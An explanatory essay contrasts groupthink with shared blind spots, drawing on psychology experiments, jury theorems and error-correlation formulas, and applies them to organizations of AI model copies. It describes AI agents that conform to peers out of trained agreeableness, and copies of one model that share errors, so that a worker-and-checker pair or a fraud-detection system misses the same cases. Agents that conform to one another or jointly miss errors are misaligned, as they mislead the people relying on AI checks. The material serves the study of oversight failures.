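# Groupthink and shared blind spots: two ways groups of similar members go wrong, and which applies to organizations of AI copies

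## Two ways a group of similar members can agree on a wrong answer

A group can agree on a wrong answer through groupthink or a shared blind spot. In groupthink, members hold back their doubts to preserve agreement, and the group settles on an answer that several of them could have corrected. With a shared blind spot, every member makes the same mistake independently, usually because they all learned the same things from the same sources. Psychologists have studied groupthink in committees and cabinets since the 1970s. The distinction now matters for AI too, because companies have begun to run many copies of one model side by side, and some writers expect whole firms to work that way. These copies are about as similar as members of a group can be. A remedy for one failure may do nothing for the other, so it helps to know which to expect in an organization of AI copies.

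The psychologist Irving Janis of Yale University introduced the term groupthink to psychology in 1971. He used it for cases where concurrence-seeking, the tendency of group members to look for agreement and hold back doubts, grows so strong that it tends to "override realistic appraisal of alternative courses of action," as quoted in Montgomery College's *Groupthink*. He was describing cohesive groups, whose members are strongly attached to the group and want to stay in it. His examples include the failed Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba and the escalation of the Vietnam War, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Janis's full model has more parts, but its core requires that members interact at least enough to learn or guess what the others think, and that they have a motive to agree.

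A shared blind spot is a kind of question on which all members tend to make the same mistake, even when each answers alone. Five accountants in different cities who have never met will misapply the same tax rule if they all learned it from the same outdated manual, and they will have no doubts to suppress.

### Two reasons to go along with others

People who interact can change their answers for reasons other than a wish to agree. *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) gave psychology its standard terms for two kinds of influence. Normative influence is influence "to conform with the positive expectations of another." A person goes along to be accepted or to avoid conflict. Informational influence is influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality." The source of the information need not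 be a person. Someone who judges one line longer than another might change their mind, without any peer pressure, after learning that a reliable measuring instrument gives the opposite result.

Deutsch and Gerard tested the distinction on 101 students at New York University, using an easy task from the psychologist Solomon Asch. Each student had to say which of three lines matched a fourth, after hearing other participants answer. The others were secretly working with the experimenters, and in each series of 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer 12 times. Each student went through two series, and so had 24 chances to copy a wrong answer.

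Students who sat face to face with three confederates made 7.08 such errors on average. Students who sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel still averaged 5.92. Asch's control subjects, who judged alone, had averaged well under one. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that much of the effect was informational, but they acknowledged that many students had not understood that their answers were anonymous, so some social pressure probably remained.

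Another condition kept the partitions and buttons and changed only the instructions. Students were told that they were on a team and that the five most accurate of twenty teams would win Broadway tickets. Errors rose to an average of 12.47 out of a possible 24. Because the prize was for accuracy, this result is evidence against the idea that a common interest in the truth protects a group. Seven of the 15 students in the team condition mentioned, unprompted, feeling obligated to the others, compared with none of the 13 in the matching condition without teams. A joint prize might also have given students more reason to trust one another's eyes. Deutsch and Gerard did not think so, because in both conditions the others were strangers who appeared to be trying to get the answer right.

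Informational influence normally produces private acceptance, a real change of opinion, according to OpenTextBC's *Influencing and Conforming*, a psychology textbook. Under normative influence, a person can say one thing and still believe another. Groupthink mainly involves normative influence, but a group can also go wrong through informational influence alone, when each member sensibly treats the others' answers as evidence and nobody is seeking approval. This process falls between groupthink and a shared blind spot because it requires interaction but no motive to agree.

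### The private-answer test

From the outside, both failures look like a group agreeing on a wrong answer. To tell them apart with the private-answer test, someone records each member's answer before the group talks, then compares those answers with the group's decision.

In a hypothetical example, two panels of five doctors answer the same 100 yes-or-no diagnostic questions. One panel is made up of old friends who trained at different schools, and the other of strangers who all learned from the same textbook. After discussion, each panel gets 12 questions wrong. A hospital that looked only at the final answers would rate the panels equal, but their members' private answers differ.

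| | Friends, different schools | Strangers, one textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers per doctor, alone | 12 | 12 |
| Questions on which a majority was wrong, alone | 1 | 12 |
| Questions the panel got wrong after discussion | 12 | 12 |
| Errors that discussion added | 11 | 0 |

The friends made 60 private errors between them, but three or more of the doctors were wrong on only one question. That is close to what chance would give. If five people each err independently 12 percent of the time, a majority of them will be wrong on between one and two questions in 100. The friends' panel kept that one error after discussion and added 11 more. The strangers also made 60 private errors, but all on the same 12 questions, so none of them had a right answer to those questions to bring to the discussion. A simple vote before anyone spoke would have cut the friends' errors from 12 to one but left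 the strangers' at 12.

Real discussions also correct some answers that the private majority got wrong, so a proper tally counts changes in both directions. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) compares discussion with a majority vote over members' independent answers, for teams of people and teams of AI agents. Its model explains success and failure by how often members withhold dissent and how accurate a single member is alone.

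The test shows that discussion led the friends to the wrong answer, but not whether they gave way to keep the peace or because they took the confidence of four colleagues as good evidence. Asking them again in private afterwards would help, since a doctor who returns to the original answer was probably only complying, while one who keeps the panel's answer was probably persuaded. The test also can't reveal a shared blind spot without an answer key, because five identical private answers look the same whether they are right or wrong.

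Writing an answer down also makes people harder to sway, which complicates using the test on them. In Deutsch and Gerard's face-to-face condition, errors fell from 7.08 to 1.67 when students first wrote their judgment on a sheet of paper that nobody would collect. Behind the partitions, even writing on an erasable pad that was wiped after each round reduced errors from 5.92 to 3.90. So a panel will probably do better during the test than on an ordinary day.

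AI systems offer a way around this, because researchers can run the same agents twice, once alone and once together. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) did this with contested questions and measured how widely the agents' positions varied. Agents working alone lost 44 percent of the variance in their positions on average, and groups ended up even less diverse in 98 of 108 comparisons. Contested questions have no answer key, so these figures measure lost variety, not error. But they show that agents lost variety without any conversation and usually lost more when they talked.

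*Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) compared three debating agents with three that reflected alone for the same number of rounds, because agents may change their answers simply from having longer to think. It expressed the result as an effective number of members, which is three if the agents' errors are independent and one if they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds, the reflecting agents were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10 independent voters and the debaters to 1.02 to 1.07, so the debaters had lost nearly all the value of having three opinions. Agents whose answers move together can still be right, and the study notes that communication can improve a decision.

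### What copies of a model share, and what can differ

A copy is one running instance of an AI model. A model's behavior depends largely on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and all its copies have the same weights. So they share whatever the model learned, including what it learned wrongly, and its default habits, such as how to read a vague request or which solution to try first. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report by Australia's Gradient Institute, that a single flaw can repeat identically across a population of copies, and that this has no parallel in a workforce of people who think independently.

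Copies can still differ in their context, meaning the instructions, documents and messages a copy sees when it answers. One copy may be the programmer and another the reviewer. One may have a search tool, or a memory file from last week's work, that the others lack. These differences can matter a good deal, because small changes in the wording of a request can sharply alter a model's output, as *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) warns. Even two copies with exactly the same context may give different answers, because a language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and usually picks among them at random.

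That randomness is not a reliable source of independent opinions. If a model answers a certain yes-or-no question wrongly 10 percent of the time, a majority vote among five copies will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If the model answers wrongly 90 percent of the time, the vote will be wrong 99 percent of the time. Polling copies therefore removes occasional errors, but it makes a wrong answer look more certain when the copies share a blind spot.

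Differences in context help with some errors but not others. A copy that has the right document can correct one that lacks it, but copies with the same weights share any false belief from training unless something in the context contradicts it. Shared context can also introduce errors, because if every copy receives the same mistaken instructions, all of them may repeat the mistake without communicating. Reid and colleagues count a common prompt, alongside a common model, as a source of shared blind spots among agents.

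The idea of organizations made of copies predates today's models. In Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016), the workers are emulations of scanned human brains. Each starts with its original's memories and habits and then diverges, and whole teams are usually copied together. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Hanson, an economist, expects that society to be much more conformist than ours because most of an emulation's companions would be near-duplicates of itself or long-familiar teammates. He still expects work teams to mix information sources and thinking styles. Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 essay *What fully automated firms will look like* applies the idea to the descendants of language models. Patel imagines copies of an "AI Sundar," named after Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers so that everything flows from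 "a single coherent vision." He presents this as an advantage, but thinks such a firm would need the market to keep its plans tied to reality, and he gives his overall picture a 25 percent chance of being roughly right. Askell and Carlsmith, of the developer Anthropic, write in *Claude's Constitution* that many instances of its model Claude may soon work autonomously and compress decades of scientific progress into a few years. Practice was more modest in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry and found few companies deliberately connecting agents. The main exception was coding tools that start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel.

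### The same distinction in AI risk analysis

In the Gradient Institute's August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues describe two paths to "false consensus," in which several AI agents come to agree on and reinforce an incorrect conclusion. On the structural path, designers use several agents for redundancy and treat agreement as confirmation, but the agents make the same errors because they share a model, training or prompts. On the dynamic path, agents shift toward whatever their peers seem to think. Reid and colleagues attribute this to training that makes models agreeable toward users, and say that this agreeableness carries over to other agents. Each agent that shifts adds to the apparent majority that the remaining agents see.

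The structural path is the same thing as a shared blind spot. The dynamic path is broader than groupthink, because an agent that follows the majority may be treating it as evidence rather than trying to fit in. Deutsch and Gerard called these informational and normative influence. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, tried to distinguish the two in six language models and found signs of both in most of them.

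The institute's 2025 report illustrates the structural path with an invented bank-fraud system. Five agents handle transaction monitoring, pattern analysis, risk scoring, compliance checking and alerts. All five are fine-tuned from one base model, which means each was given extra training for its job. Fraudsters find a linguistic pattern that the base model consistently misclassifies. All five agents miss it, and because they agree, the system reports high confidence that the transactions are legitimate. The fraud continues until human auditors spot the pattern. The agents share this blind spot despite their separate roles and extra training, and exact copies would differ from each other even less.

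Reid and colleagues compare this with a panel of AI strategists at a consulting firm. One agent pushes early for an aggressive social media campaign, the others go along with it, and the plan ends up omitting trade shows and business partnerships. If asked separately, the agents would probably have given more varied answers. The 2025 report suggests testing for both problems by questioning agents separately. For conformity, testers would compare how often agents criticize a proposal alone and in a group. For the fraud system, they would give each agent the same transactions, including kinds of fraud that were not in its training data. The testers must know beforehand which transactions are fraudulent, because five agents with the same blind spot can agree on a wrong answer.

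## Groupthink: Janis's account and what the tests found

Janis's theory began with President John F. Kennedy's decision to approve the Bay of Pigs invasion. In April 1961 the CIA landed a small brigade of Cuban exiles there to overthrow Fidel Castro, and Castro's forces defeated it within three days. Kennedy had gone over the plan with some of the most accomplished people in American government, and Janis wondered how they could have fallen for it. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, he found himself suggesting during a seminar that the White House group had behaved like the ordinary citizens he studied, who tended to seek concurrence when they had a strong "we" feeling.

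In an early draft of his essay on groupthink, Janis ruled out stupidity as an explanation for the groups' bad decisions. He also thought it was not enough to look separately at each man's passing moods or the "chronic blind spots" that came from his own prejudices. These blind spots differ from one person to the next, and Janis did not consider in that draft that everyone in the room might have the same one.

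### From conditions to a bad decision

Janis developed the idea of groupthink in books published in 1972 and 1982. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) describes his finished model as a causal chain. Certain conditions lead a group to seek concurrence, which produces a set of symptoms. These symptoms accompany defects in how the group decides, and the defects make a good outcome unlikely.

Janis held that cohesion is the central condition for groupthink. A group needs at least moderate cohesion to fall into it, but cohesion alone is not enough. Four features of the organization raise the risk: the group is insulated from outsiders, its leader promotes a preferred answer, it has no methodical procedure for comparing options, and its members have similar social backgrounds and ideology. Groupthink is also more likely in situations where the group faces a serious threat and sees little hope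 of a better option than the leader's proposal, or where members' self-esteem is temporarily low because they have recently failed, find the task too hard, or see no morally acceptable choice.

Janis's 1972 version of the model did not include similarity among members. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) traces its addition to Janis's later study of the Watergate cover-up. In the model, similarity does harm only by increasing concurrence-seeking, not by giving members a shared blind spot.

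Janis attributed concurrence-seeking mainly to an inner reluctance to create disunity, rather than to fear. He expected members of a close group to worry less than others about punishment for speaking up, because they feel accepted. But their reluctance to create disunity grows with cohesion, and it inclines them to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes and to judge it less critically, even in their own thinking.

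According to Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, Janis sorted eight symptoms of groupthink into three types. One type, overestimating the group, consists of an illusion of invulnerability and an unquestioned belief in the group's own morality. Kennedy's advisers assumed that they could keep the American role in the invasion secret, even after the news began to leak. Janis's evidence for the belief in morality was mostly what people left unsaid. The historian Arthur Schlesinger, one of Kennedy's advisers, put strong objections in a memorandum but held them back in meetings. Kennedy invited Senator J. William Fulbright to speak against the plan, listened to him, and moved to the next item without asking for reactions.

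Two more symptoms are forms of closed-mindedness. One is a stereotyped view of opponents. The advisers wrongly believed that obsolete bombers could destroy Castro's air force in a surprise attack, that his army was weak, and that he was not clever enough to put down uprisings in support of the exiles. The other is collective rationalization, which Janis illustrated with an example from the Vietnam War. When someone asked what would happen if six weeks of bombing did not bring North Vietnam to the negotiating table, the answer was that another four weeks would.

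The remaining four symptoms are pressures toward uniformity, and all four appeared in the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion. Kennedy let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately instead of asking who else shared it. At the most important meeting, he asked members for their votes but did not call on Schlesinger, whose misgivings he knew about. Janis counted this as direct pressure on dissenters, although he also thought Kennedy had asked more skeptical questions than anyone else. Schlesinger's silence was self-censorship, and he later reproached himself for raising only "a few timid questions." Colleagues take such silence for agreement, which creates an illusion of unanimity. Kennedy, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara actually had widely differing assumptions about the plan.

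The last symptom is that some members, whom Janis called mindguards, shield the group from unwelcome information. Attorney General Robert Kennedy took Schlesinger aside at a birthday party and told him the president had made up his mind and everyone should now help. Rusk never passed on objections from three officials outside the group who had learned of the plan.

Janis expected such a group to decide badly in seven ways. It considers few alternatives and too few objectives. It does not examine the risks of its preferred option or reconsider options it has rejected. It seeks little advice from experts, favors facts that support its choice, and makes no plans for setbacks.

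Janis's best evidence that the process was at fault, not the people, was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He argued that nearly the same advisers handled it well after Kennedy changed how they worked, and he partly based his recommended remedies on those changes. But the psychologist Clark McCauley reanalyzed Janis's cases in 1989 and, Esser reports, divided the missile crisis into two stages, which makes the contrast less clear. The group first agreed quickly on a tough military response, which McCauley classed as groupthink, then argued carefully about what form the response should take.

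### Later doubts about the Bay of Pigs

In 1998 Roderick Kramer re-examined the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions with far better sources than Janis had, including declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs. He concluded that Janis had overstated the role of group dynamics. In Kramer's view, Kennedy judged his options mainly by their political consequences and wanted above all to avoid political losses and damage to his reputation. Rose sums up the finding as evidence of politics, "not necessarily groupthink." Robert Kennedy's remark at the birthday party fits both accounts. Janis saw it as mindguarding, but if Kramer is right, it may simply have been an accurate report that the president had decided, for reasons that Schlesinger's objections did not address.

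*Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) keeps the focus on the group but attributes both disasters to a "runaway norm." McCauley saw the Bay of Pigs as compliance, in which members agreed in public without being privately convinced. Janis had put more weight on real changes of belief.

The case also contains some of both failures. Schlesinger's memorandum and the three officials' objections show that some people privately had correct answers that the group did not use, as groupthink predicts. But the advisers' false beliefs about Castro's forces came largely from faulty intelligence, as Janis acknowledged. More open discussion would have helped correct those beliefs only if someone present had known better or had thought to question the CIA's planners, and Janis complained that nobody did.

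### Agreement as reassurance

Janis explained the symptoms as a joint effort to protect self-esteem and stay calm. People who share responsibility for a grave decision are anxious. Every report of a setback makes them doubt their own judgment and morals, and agreeing with each other relieves that doubt. An illusion of invulnerability makes a risk less frightening, a belief in the group's morality prevents shame, and a low opinion of the enemy makes the mission feel righteous.

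Open disagreement takes this comfort away, because members can no longer feel sure of the decision. They have to find out how serious the risks are, and they may discover that they were about to make a terrible mistake. To avoid this, they stress the points they agree on and leave the rest alone, often without quite realizing it. Janis noted that when people who respect one another's opinions all agree, each is likely to feel that the belief must be true. Groupthink therefore includes some informational influence, since members treat unanimity as evidence, even though the motive behind it is emotional. It also requires members with self-esteem to protect, which is an obvious difficulty in applying the theory to software.

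Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues, in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992), shifted the emphasis from each member's self-esteem to the group's image. In their version, members must first think of themselves as a group, which gives them a shared image to defend, and something must then threaten that image. Members respond with whatever tactics will preserve it, which can include many of Janis's symptoms. This version predicts more directly than Janis's that a threatened group should decide better if it has an excuse for failing, because failure would then reflect less badly on it.

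### Experiments with threatened groups

Turner and colleagues first tested cohesion and threat on 180 undergraduates in 60 groups of three. The groups had to advise a factory where work kept piling up at the station of an aging employee named Joe. Solutions could score from 1 to 7. Hiring more workers, when none were available, scored 1, promoting Joe scored 4, and rotating all the workers every hour scored 7. Most groups tend to settle on moving Joe out of the job, which scores 3.

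To create cohesion, the experimenters gave half the groups a name and name tags and had them spend five minutes listing what they had in common. The other groups had no name and listed their differences. To create threat, the experimenters pointed a video camera at half the groups and told them that recordings of groups that worked badly would be used as training material on campus and in companies. In a later experiment with 123 students, every group received the cohesion treatment. Some of the threatened groups also heard background music, and the experimenters told them it was distracting and likely to hurt their performance. Tests on 40 other groups had shown that the music made no difference, so it only gave the groups an excuse for doing badly.

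| Average solution score (1 to 7) | Low threat | High threat | High threat with an excuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, less cohesive groups | 2.32 | 3.87 | not tested |
| First study, cohesive groups | 3.40 | 2.39 | not tested |
| Later study, cohesive groups | 3.66 | 2.17 | 3.68 |

Threat hurt the groups that had a shared identity but not the less cohesive ones, so the camera did not simply make individuals too nervous to think. The excuse removed the harm. In the first study, the gap between threatened and unthreatened cohesive groups was not statistically significant. The later study found a similar gap, and its threatened groups without an excuse did significantly worse than the groups in the other two conditions. Earlier experiments had not produced worse decisions under groupthink conditions.

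Other results fit Janis's theory less well. Groups with neither cohesion nor threat did as badly as the groups expected to show groupthink. The symptoms were also not concentrated in the groups where the theory predicts them. In the first study, members of cohesive groups reported less discomfort about raising disagreements. This may not count heavily against Janis, because he expected fear of punishment to fall in close groups. The self-restraint he had in mind goes unnoticed, so a questionnaire about discomfort cannot detect it.

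One small result suggests that the threatened, cohesive groups lacked judgment more than ideas. The alternatives they remembered discussing and rejecting averaged 2.93, better than the solutions they adopted. But Turner and colleagues did not record what members would have chosen alone, so nobody can apply the private-answer test to these groups. Their explanation of the excuse also relied on self-handicapping, in which people who expect to fail arrange a reason for failure in advance, and a group can do that without anyone hiding a doubt.

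### Cohesion and directive leaders, taken separately

Most other experiments tested one or two of Janis's conditions at a time, and they gave little support to cohesion, the condition he thought most important. Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies and found weak or no support for a link between cohesion and groupthink. In a 1977 experiment by Matie Flowers, 40 groups of four friends or four strangers discussed a crisis at a school, and friendship had no effect. In Carrie Leana's experiment with 52 groups, strangers held back more information than students who had worked together in class for 15 weeks. Leana's finding is harder to reconcile with Janis's account than the one about discomfort, because she measured which facts people mentioned, not how they felt.

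Brian Mullen and colleagues (1994) pooled nine laboratory studies and found no overall relationship between a group's cohesion and the quality of its decisions. Their results did suggest that cohesion might do harm in large groups when it rests on members' liking for one another rather than on commitment to the task or pride in the group.

Directive leaders had a more consistent effect. In Flowers's experiment, groups whose leaders pressed for their own solution proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. In Leana's experiment, groups with directive leaders also proposed fewer solutions, and they tended to adopt the leader's answer. Yet their members privately expressed less agreement with that answer than members of groups with participative leaders did. This is about the closest the older groupthink experiments come to testing members' private answers, and it suggests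 normative influence. A 1982 study by Eugene Fodor and Terry Smith found a similar effect for leaders with a strong need for power, whose groups shared less information and considered fewer proposals.

Aldag and Fuller objected that it is nearly true by definition that a forceful leader narrows a discussion. A group will consider few options if its leader pushes one and discourages others. These studies also did not show that the narrower discussions led to worse decisions. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, concluded that experiments on cohesion and leadership style had found no harm to performance.

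Philip Tetlock and colleagues found a similar pattern in historical cases in 1992. They used a standard set of descriptions to code how historians and other writers had portrayed ten decisions. Insulation, biased leadership and poor procedures were strongly linked, statistically, to concurrence-seeking, while cohesion and stressful situations were linked to it weakly or not at all. This is fairly encouraging for someone designing a committee, because a chair can change the procedure more easily than the members' affection for one another.

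### The case against the model, and the replies

Aldag and Fuller thought these mixed results were a reason to replace the model. They argued that no study had tested all of it and none had produced results entirely consistent with it. When researchers analyzed questionnaires statistically, the symptoms and defects did not form the clusters Janis proposed. Some symptoms, such as confidence in a decision and pressure to reach consensus, occur in most groups, including successful ones. Most of the supporting evidence came from looking back at disasters. People who know that a decision failed tend to infer that the process behind it was bad, so they are likely to find symptoms if they look for them.

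They also questioned the motive Janis gave for members' silence. A member may keep quiet out of loyalty to a faction, to protect a career or to save influence for later. From outside, this looks the same as concurrence-seeking, but the silence would be calculated, and easing the group's anxieties would not end it.

Won-Woo Park made the most ambitious attempt at a full test of Janis's model in 2000, with 256 students in 64 groups of four. He measured 24 variables during and after a 50-minute role-playing exercise. Of the 23 relationships the model predicts, only two were significant in the predicted direction and seven in the opposite direction. Park called Janis's predictions partially correct, but Ramon Aldag, writing in The Psychologist in 2022, considered that far too generous.

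One defense of Janis's account is that the experiments rarely created the kind of group he described. Janis wrote about close colleagues deciding on war, while most experimenters studied students who had just met and had nothing at stake, as Park acknowledged of his own groups. Turner and colleagues added that putting friends together does not guarantee that they see themselves as a group. The kind of bond also seems to matter. Rose's review describes a 1993 experiment by Paul Bernthal and Chester Insko that found more groupthink when cohesion was social and emotional than when it was based on the task.

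Measurement was also poor. Esser reports that one commercial questionnaire on groupthink had reliabilities between .02 and .46 for the individual symptoms, on a scale where 1 means the questions for a symptom agree perfectly. With instruments that unreliable, a researcher could easily miss a real effect.

Another answer, proposed by Esser and a colleague, is to treat groupthink as a syndrome, which a doctor can diagnose without every symptom. A group with no enemy, for example, would not show the symptom of stereotyping one. Janis was stricter. As Aldag and Fuller point out, he wrote in 1989 that "practically all the symptoms" should be present, along with the conditions and the defects. Turner and Pratkanis found no published support for that strict reading, or for the idea that groupthink grows steadily worse as conditions accumulate. They preferred a liberal reading in which the outcome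 depends on the particular mix of conditions. This reading fits the evidence better but makes the model much less useful for predicting which groups will fail.

Hindsight probably doesn't fully explain the historical evidence. When Tetlock and colleagues coded Janis's original cases, they identified the same ones as groupthink. They also found that the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980 did not fit the pattern, so their method did not simply label failures as groupthink.

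In 2005, Robert Baron offered another explanation for the failed tests. He argued, as Rose notes, that groupthink occurs in a far wider range of groups than Janis envisioned. If so, comparing cohesive groups with ordinary ones will often show little difference, because the ordinary groups have the symptoms too. The poor scores of Turner and colleagues' relaxed, loosely connected groups are at least compatible with this, though a bad decision alone does not prove that anyone suppressed a doubt. Baron's argument keeps Janis's symptoms but drops the special conditions, so even a committee with no crisis and no great loyalty among its members could fall into groupthink.

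### Does similarity itself make people conform?

Similarity among members is the most relevant of Janis's conditions here, but groupthink researchers have rarely isolated it. McCauley named similarity, insulation, and a leader who promotes a preferred answer as the three best predictors of groupthink, but he had only eight decisions to work with and relied on Janis's own descriptions of them. The name-tag groups in the 1992 experiments are also suggestive, because the experimenters created cohesion partly by listing shared traits. However, they changed the group's name at the same time, so it is unclear which part of the treatment mattered.

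Better evidence comes from *Ethnic diversity deflates price bubbles* (2014), in which Levine, Apfelbaum and colleagues set up experimental stock markets in Southeast Asia and North America. They randomly assigned participants, who traded for real money, to ethnically uniform or mixed markets. Prices matched the stocks' true values 58 percent better in the mixed markets. In the uniform markets, overpricing was higher and traders' errors were more strongly correlated. Apfelbaum stressed in *Ethnic diversity reduces risk of market bubbles* (2014) that the difference arose more because uniformity made traders less accurate than because diversity made them more accurate.

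Levine and colleagues' explanation is that traders among similar people trusted one another's decisions too much and scrutinized them less. This is informational influence, so similarity can make people follow one another without the emotional pressures that Janis described.

The finance professor Jayanth Varma found the theory plausible but was not impressed by the experiment. In *Ethnic diversity and price bubbles*, he objected that the uniform markets in both places contained only traders from the locally dominant ethnic group, with no uniform markets of minority traders for comparison. Something about the dominant group, or about the minority traders who appeared only in mixed markets, might explain part of the difference.

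Gaither, Apfelbaum and colleagues, in *Mere Membership in Racially Diverse Groups Reduces Conformity* (2018), used a method closer to Asch's. White participants joined groups of four. The other three members worked for the researchers and regularly recommended admitting clearly inferior college applicants. Participants agreed with the others significantly less often when the group was racially mixed than when everyone was white. The result held in an online version, which removed many of the cues people pick up face to face. It shows that the makeup of a group can change how readily a person accepts a bad answer from it, but the study tested only white participants, so it leaves open whether others would react the same way.

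The effect may also come from changes in the existing members. Brookings (2018) describes an experiment in which adding a socially different newcomer made a group more likely to solve a problem. The original members became more willing to change their minds, and the newcomer did not have to supply the answer.

These experiments all varied how alike people looked or felt, but not what they had learned, so they are evidence about conformity rather than shared blind spots.

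## Shared blind spots: how common knowledge and training correlate errors

People who never talk to one another can't fall into groupthink, but they can still all be wrong together. The classic reason for hoping otherwise is the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, which concerns a group voting between two answers, one of them correct. If all the voters are right equally often, and more than half the time, and their mistakes are independent, then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. In a very large group, it is almost certain to be right.

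If voters err independently and each is right 70 percent of the time, a majority vote of three is right about 78 percent of the time, a vote of nine about 90 percent, and a vote of 101 well over 99.9 percent. Nine voters reach a wrong decision only when at least five of them err on the same question, which rarely happens when their errors are independent.

The improvement depends on that independence. If the nine voters always got the same questions wrong, the majority would be right 70 percent of the time, as often as one voter.

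### Why secret votes are not independent

Votes may not be independent even when nobody influences anyone else, as in a secret ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never interact may still have heard the same witness, learned the same concepts and methods, or sat in the same hot and noisy room. One juror's error is some evidence that the witness was misleading, which makes it more likely that the other jurors are wrong too.

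*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) shows that enlarging such a jury helps it outvote members who misread the evidence, but doesn't help when the evidence itself is misleading. As the jury grows, its accuracy therefore approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads in one trial out of 20, even a jury of thousands will be right only about 95 percent of the time.

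Theorists have tried to rescue Condorcet's conclusion by considering each set of circumstances separately. Among jurors who all heard the same lying witness, for example, the remaining mistakes may well be independent. But the theorem then requires each juror to be right more than half the time even when the witness lies convincingly, which is implausible. A later theorem makes the weaker assumption that members' accuracy is above one-half by any given margin at least as often as it is below by that margin. Under this assumption, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off below 100 percent unless circumstances never mislead them (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2012).

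Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that majority votes in large groups remain reliable if the average correlation between pairs of voters is small enough. Kaniovski (2008) analyzed juries whose members are all equally accurate and found that, in one model, positive correlation makes the verdict less reliable. In that model, adding members to a correlated jury can make its verdict less reliable until the jury reaches a certain size.

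### How much nine opinions are worth

The error correlation, ρ, measures how much members' mistakes fall on the same questions. For two members, it is the ordinary correlation between their lists of scores, where a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer scores 0. A value of 0 means their mistakes coincide no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always coincide.

If a group has n members and every pair has the same ρ, its effective number of members is

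**n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)**

The formula is based on how much the share of members who are wrong varies from question to question. In a large group of independent, equally accurate members, that share hardly varies, because one member's mistake is usually offset by another's correct answer. Correlated errors multiply the variance of the share by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number is the size of an independent group whose share would have the same variance.

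With ρ at 0.4, nine members count as 9/4.2, or about 2.1, independent members. Five count as 1.9, and a hundred count as less than 2.5. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which here is 2.5, however many members the group has. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces nine members to an effective five and caps the effective number at ten.

The formula assumes that all pairs are about equally correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which found a correlation close to 0.4 in a panel of nine AI models, credits it to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed similarly that, for numerical estimates, a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and the value of each further source can fall very quickly.

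Often only two members matter, because one does the work and the other checks it. If they err at rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong on the same question is

**p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap that chance alone would produce, and the rest comes from correlation. Suppose the worker errs on 10 percent of yes-or-no questions and the checker on 5 percent. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5 percent of questions, so the checker misses one in 20 of the worker's mistakes. With ρ at 0.4, both are wrong on 3.1 percent, and the checker misses almost a third. At worst, the worker also errs on every question the checker gets wrong. Both are then wrong on 5 percent, and the checker misses half the worker's mistakes. Even then, ρ is only about 0.69, because it can't reach 1 when two members err at different rates. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no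 question must match, so whenever both are wrong, the checker appears to confirm the worker's answer.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to show that a less correlated checker is not necessarily better. If a new checker's ρ with the worker is 0.2 instead of 0.4, but it errs on 12 percent of questions instead of 5, the worker and checker will still both be wrong on about 3.1 percent of questions.

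### When some questions are harder than others

Neither formula explains where the correlation comes from. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that it can arise among people who work separately, because some questions are harder than others. The paper studied N-version programming, a technique for critical systems such as flight controls. Several teams each write a program to the same requirements, a computer runs all the programs at once, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. Engineers borrowed the idea from hardware, where spare parts usually wear out at different times. Programs fail because of design mistakes instead, and two teams can make mistakes that show up on the same input.

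Eckhardt and Lee imagined a large population of programmers who might be hired for the job. For each input x, they let θ(x) be the share of those programmers whose program would fail on it. They called θ the intensity of coincident errors, but difficulty is a simpler name. If a company picks two programmers at random, the chance that both programs fail on x is θ(x) squared. Averaging over all inputs gives

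**chance that both fail = p² + the variance of θ**

where p is the average failure rate. Independence would give p² alone, so joint failures exceed the independent rate by exactly the variance of difficulty. The excess disappears only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. A low failure rate does not help, because programs that almost never fail may do so on the same few inputs.

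They illustrated this with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40 percent of the time, and under another 60 percent. The two conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time overall. Although neither coin affects the other, they land tails together 26 percent of the time instead of 25. The extra percentage point is the variance of the two probabilities.

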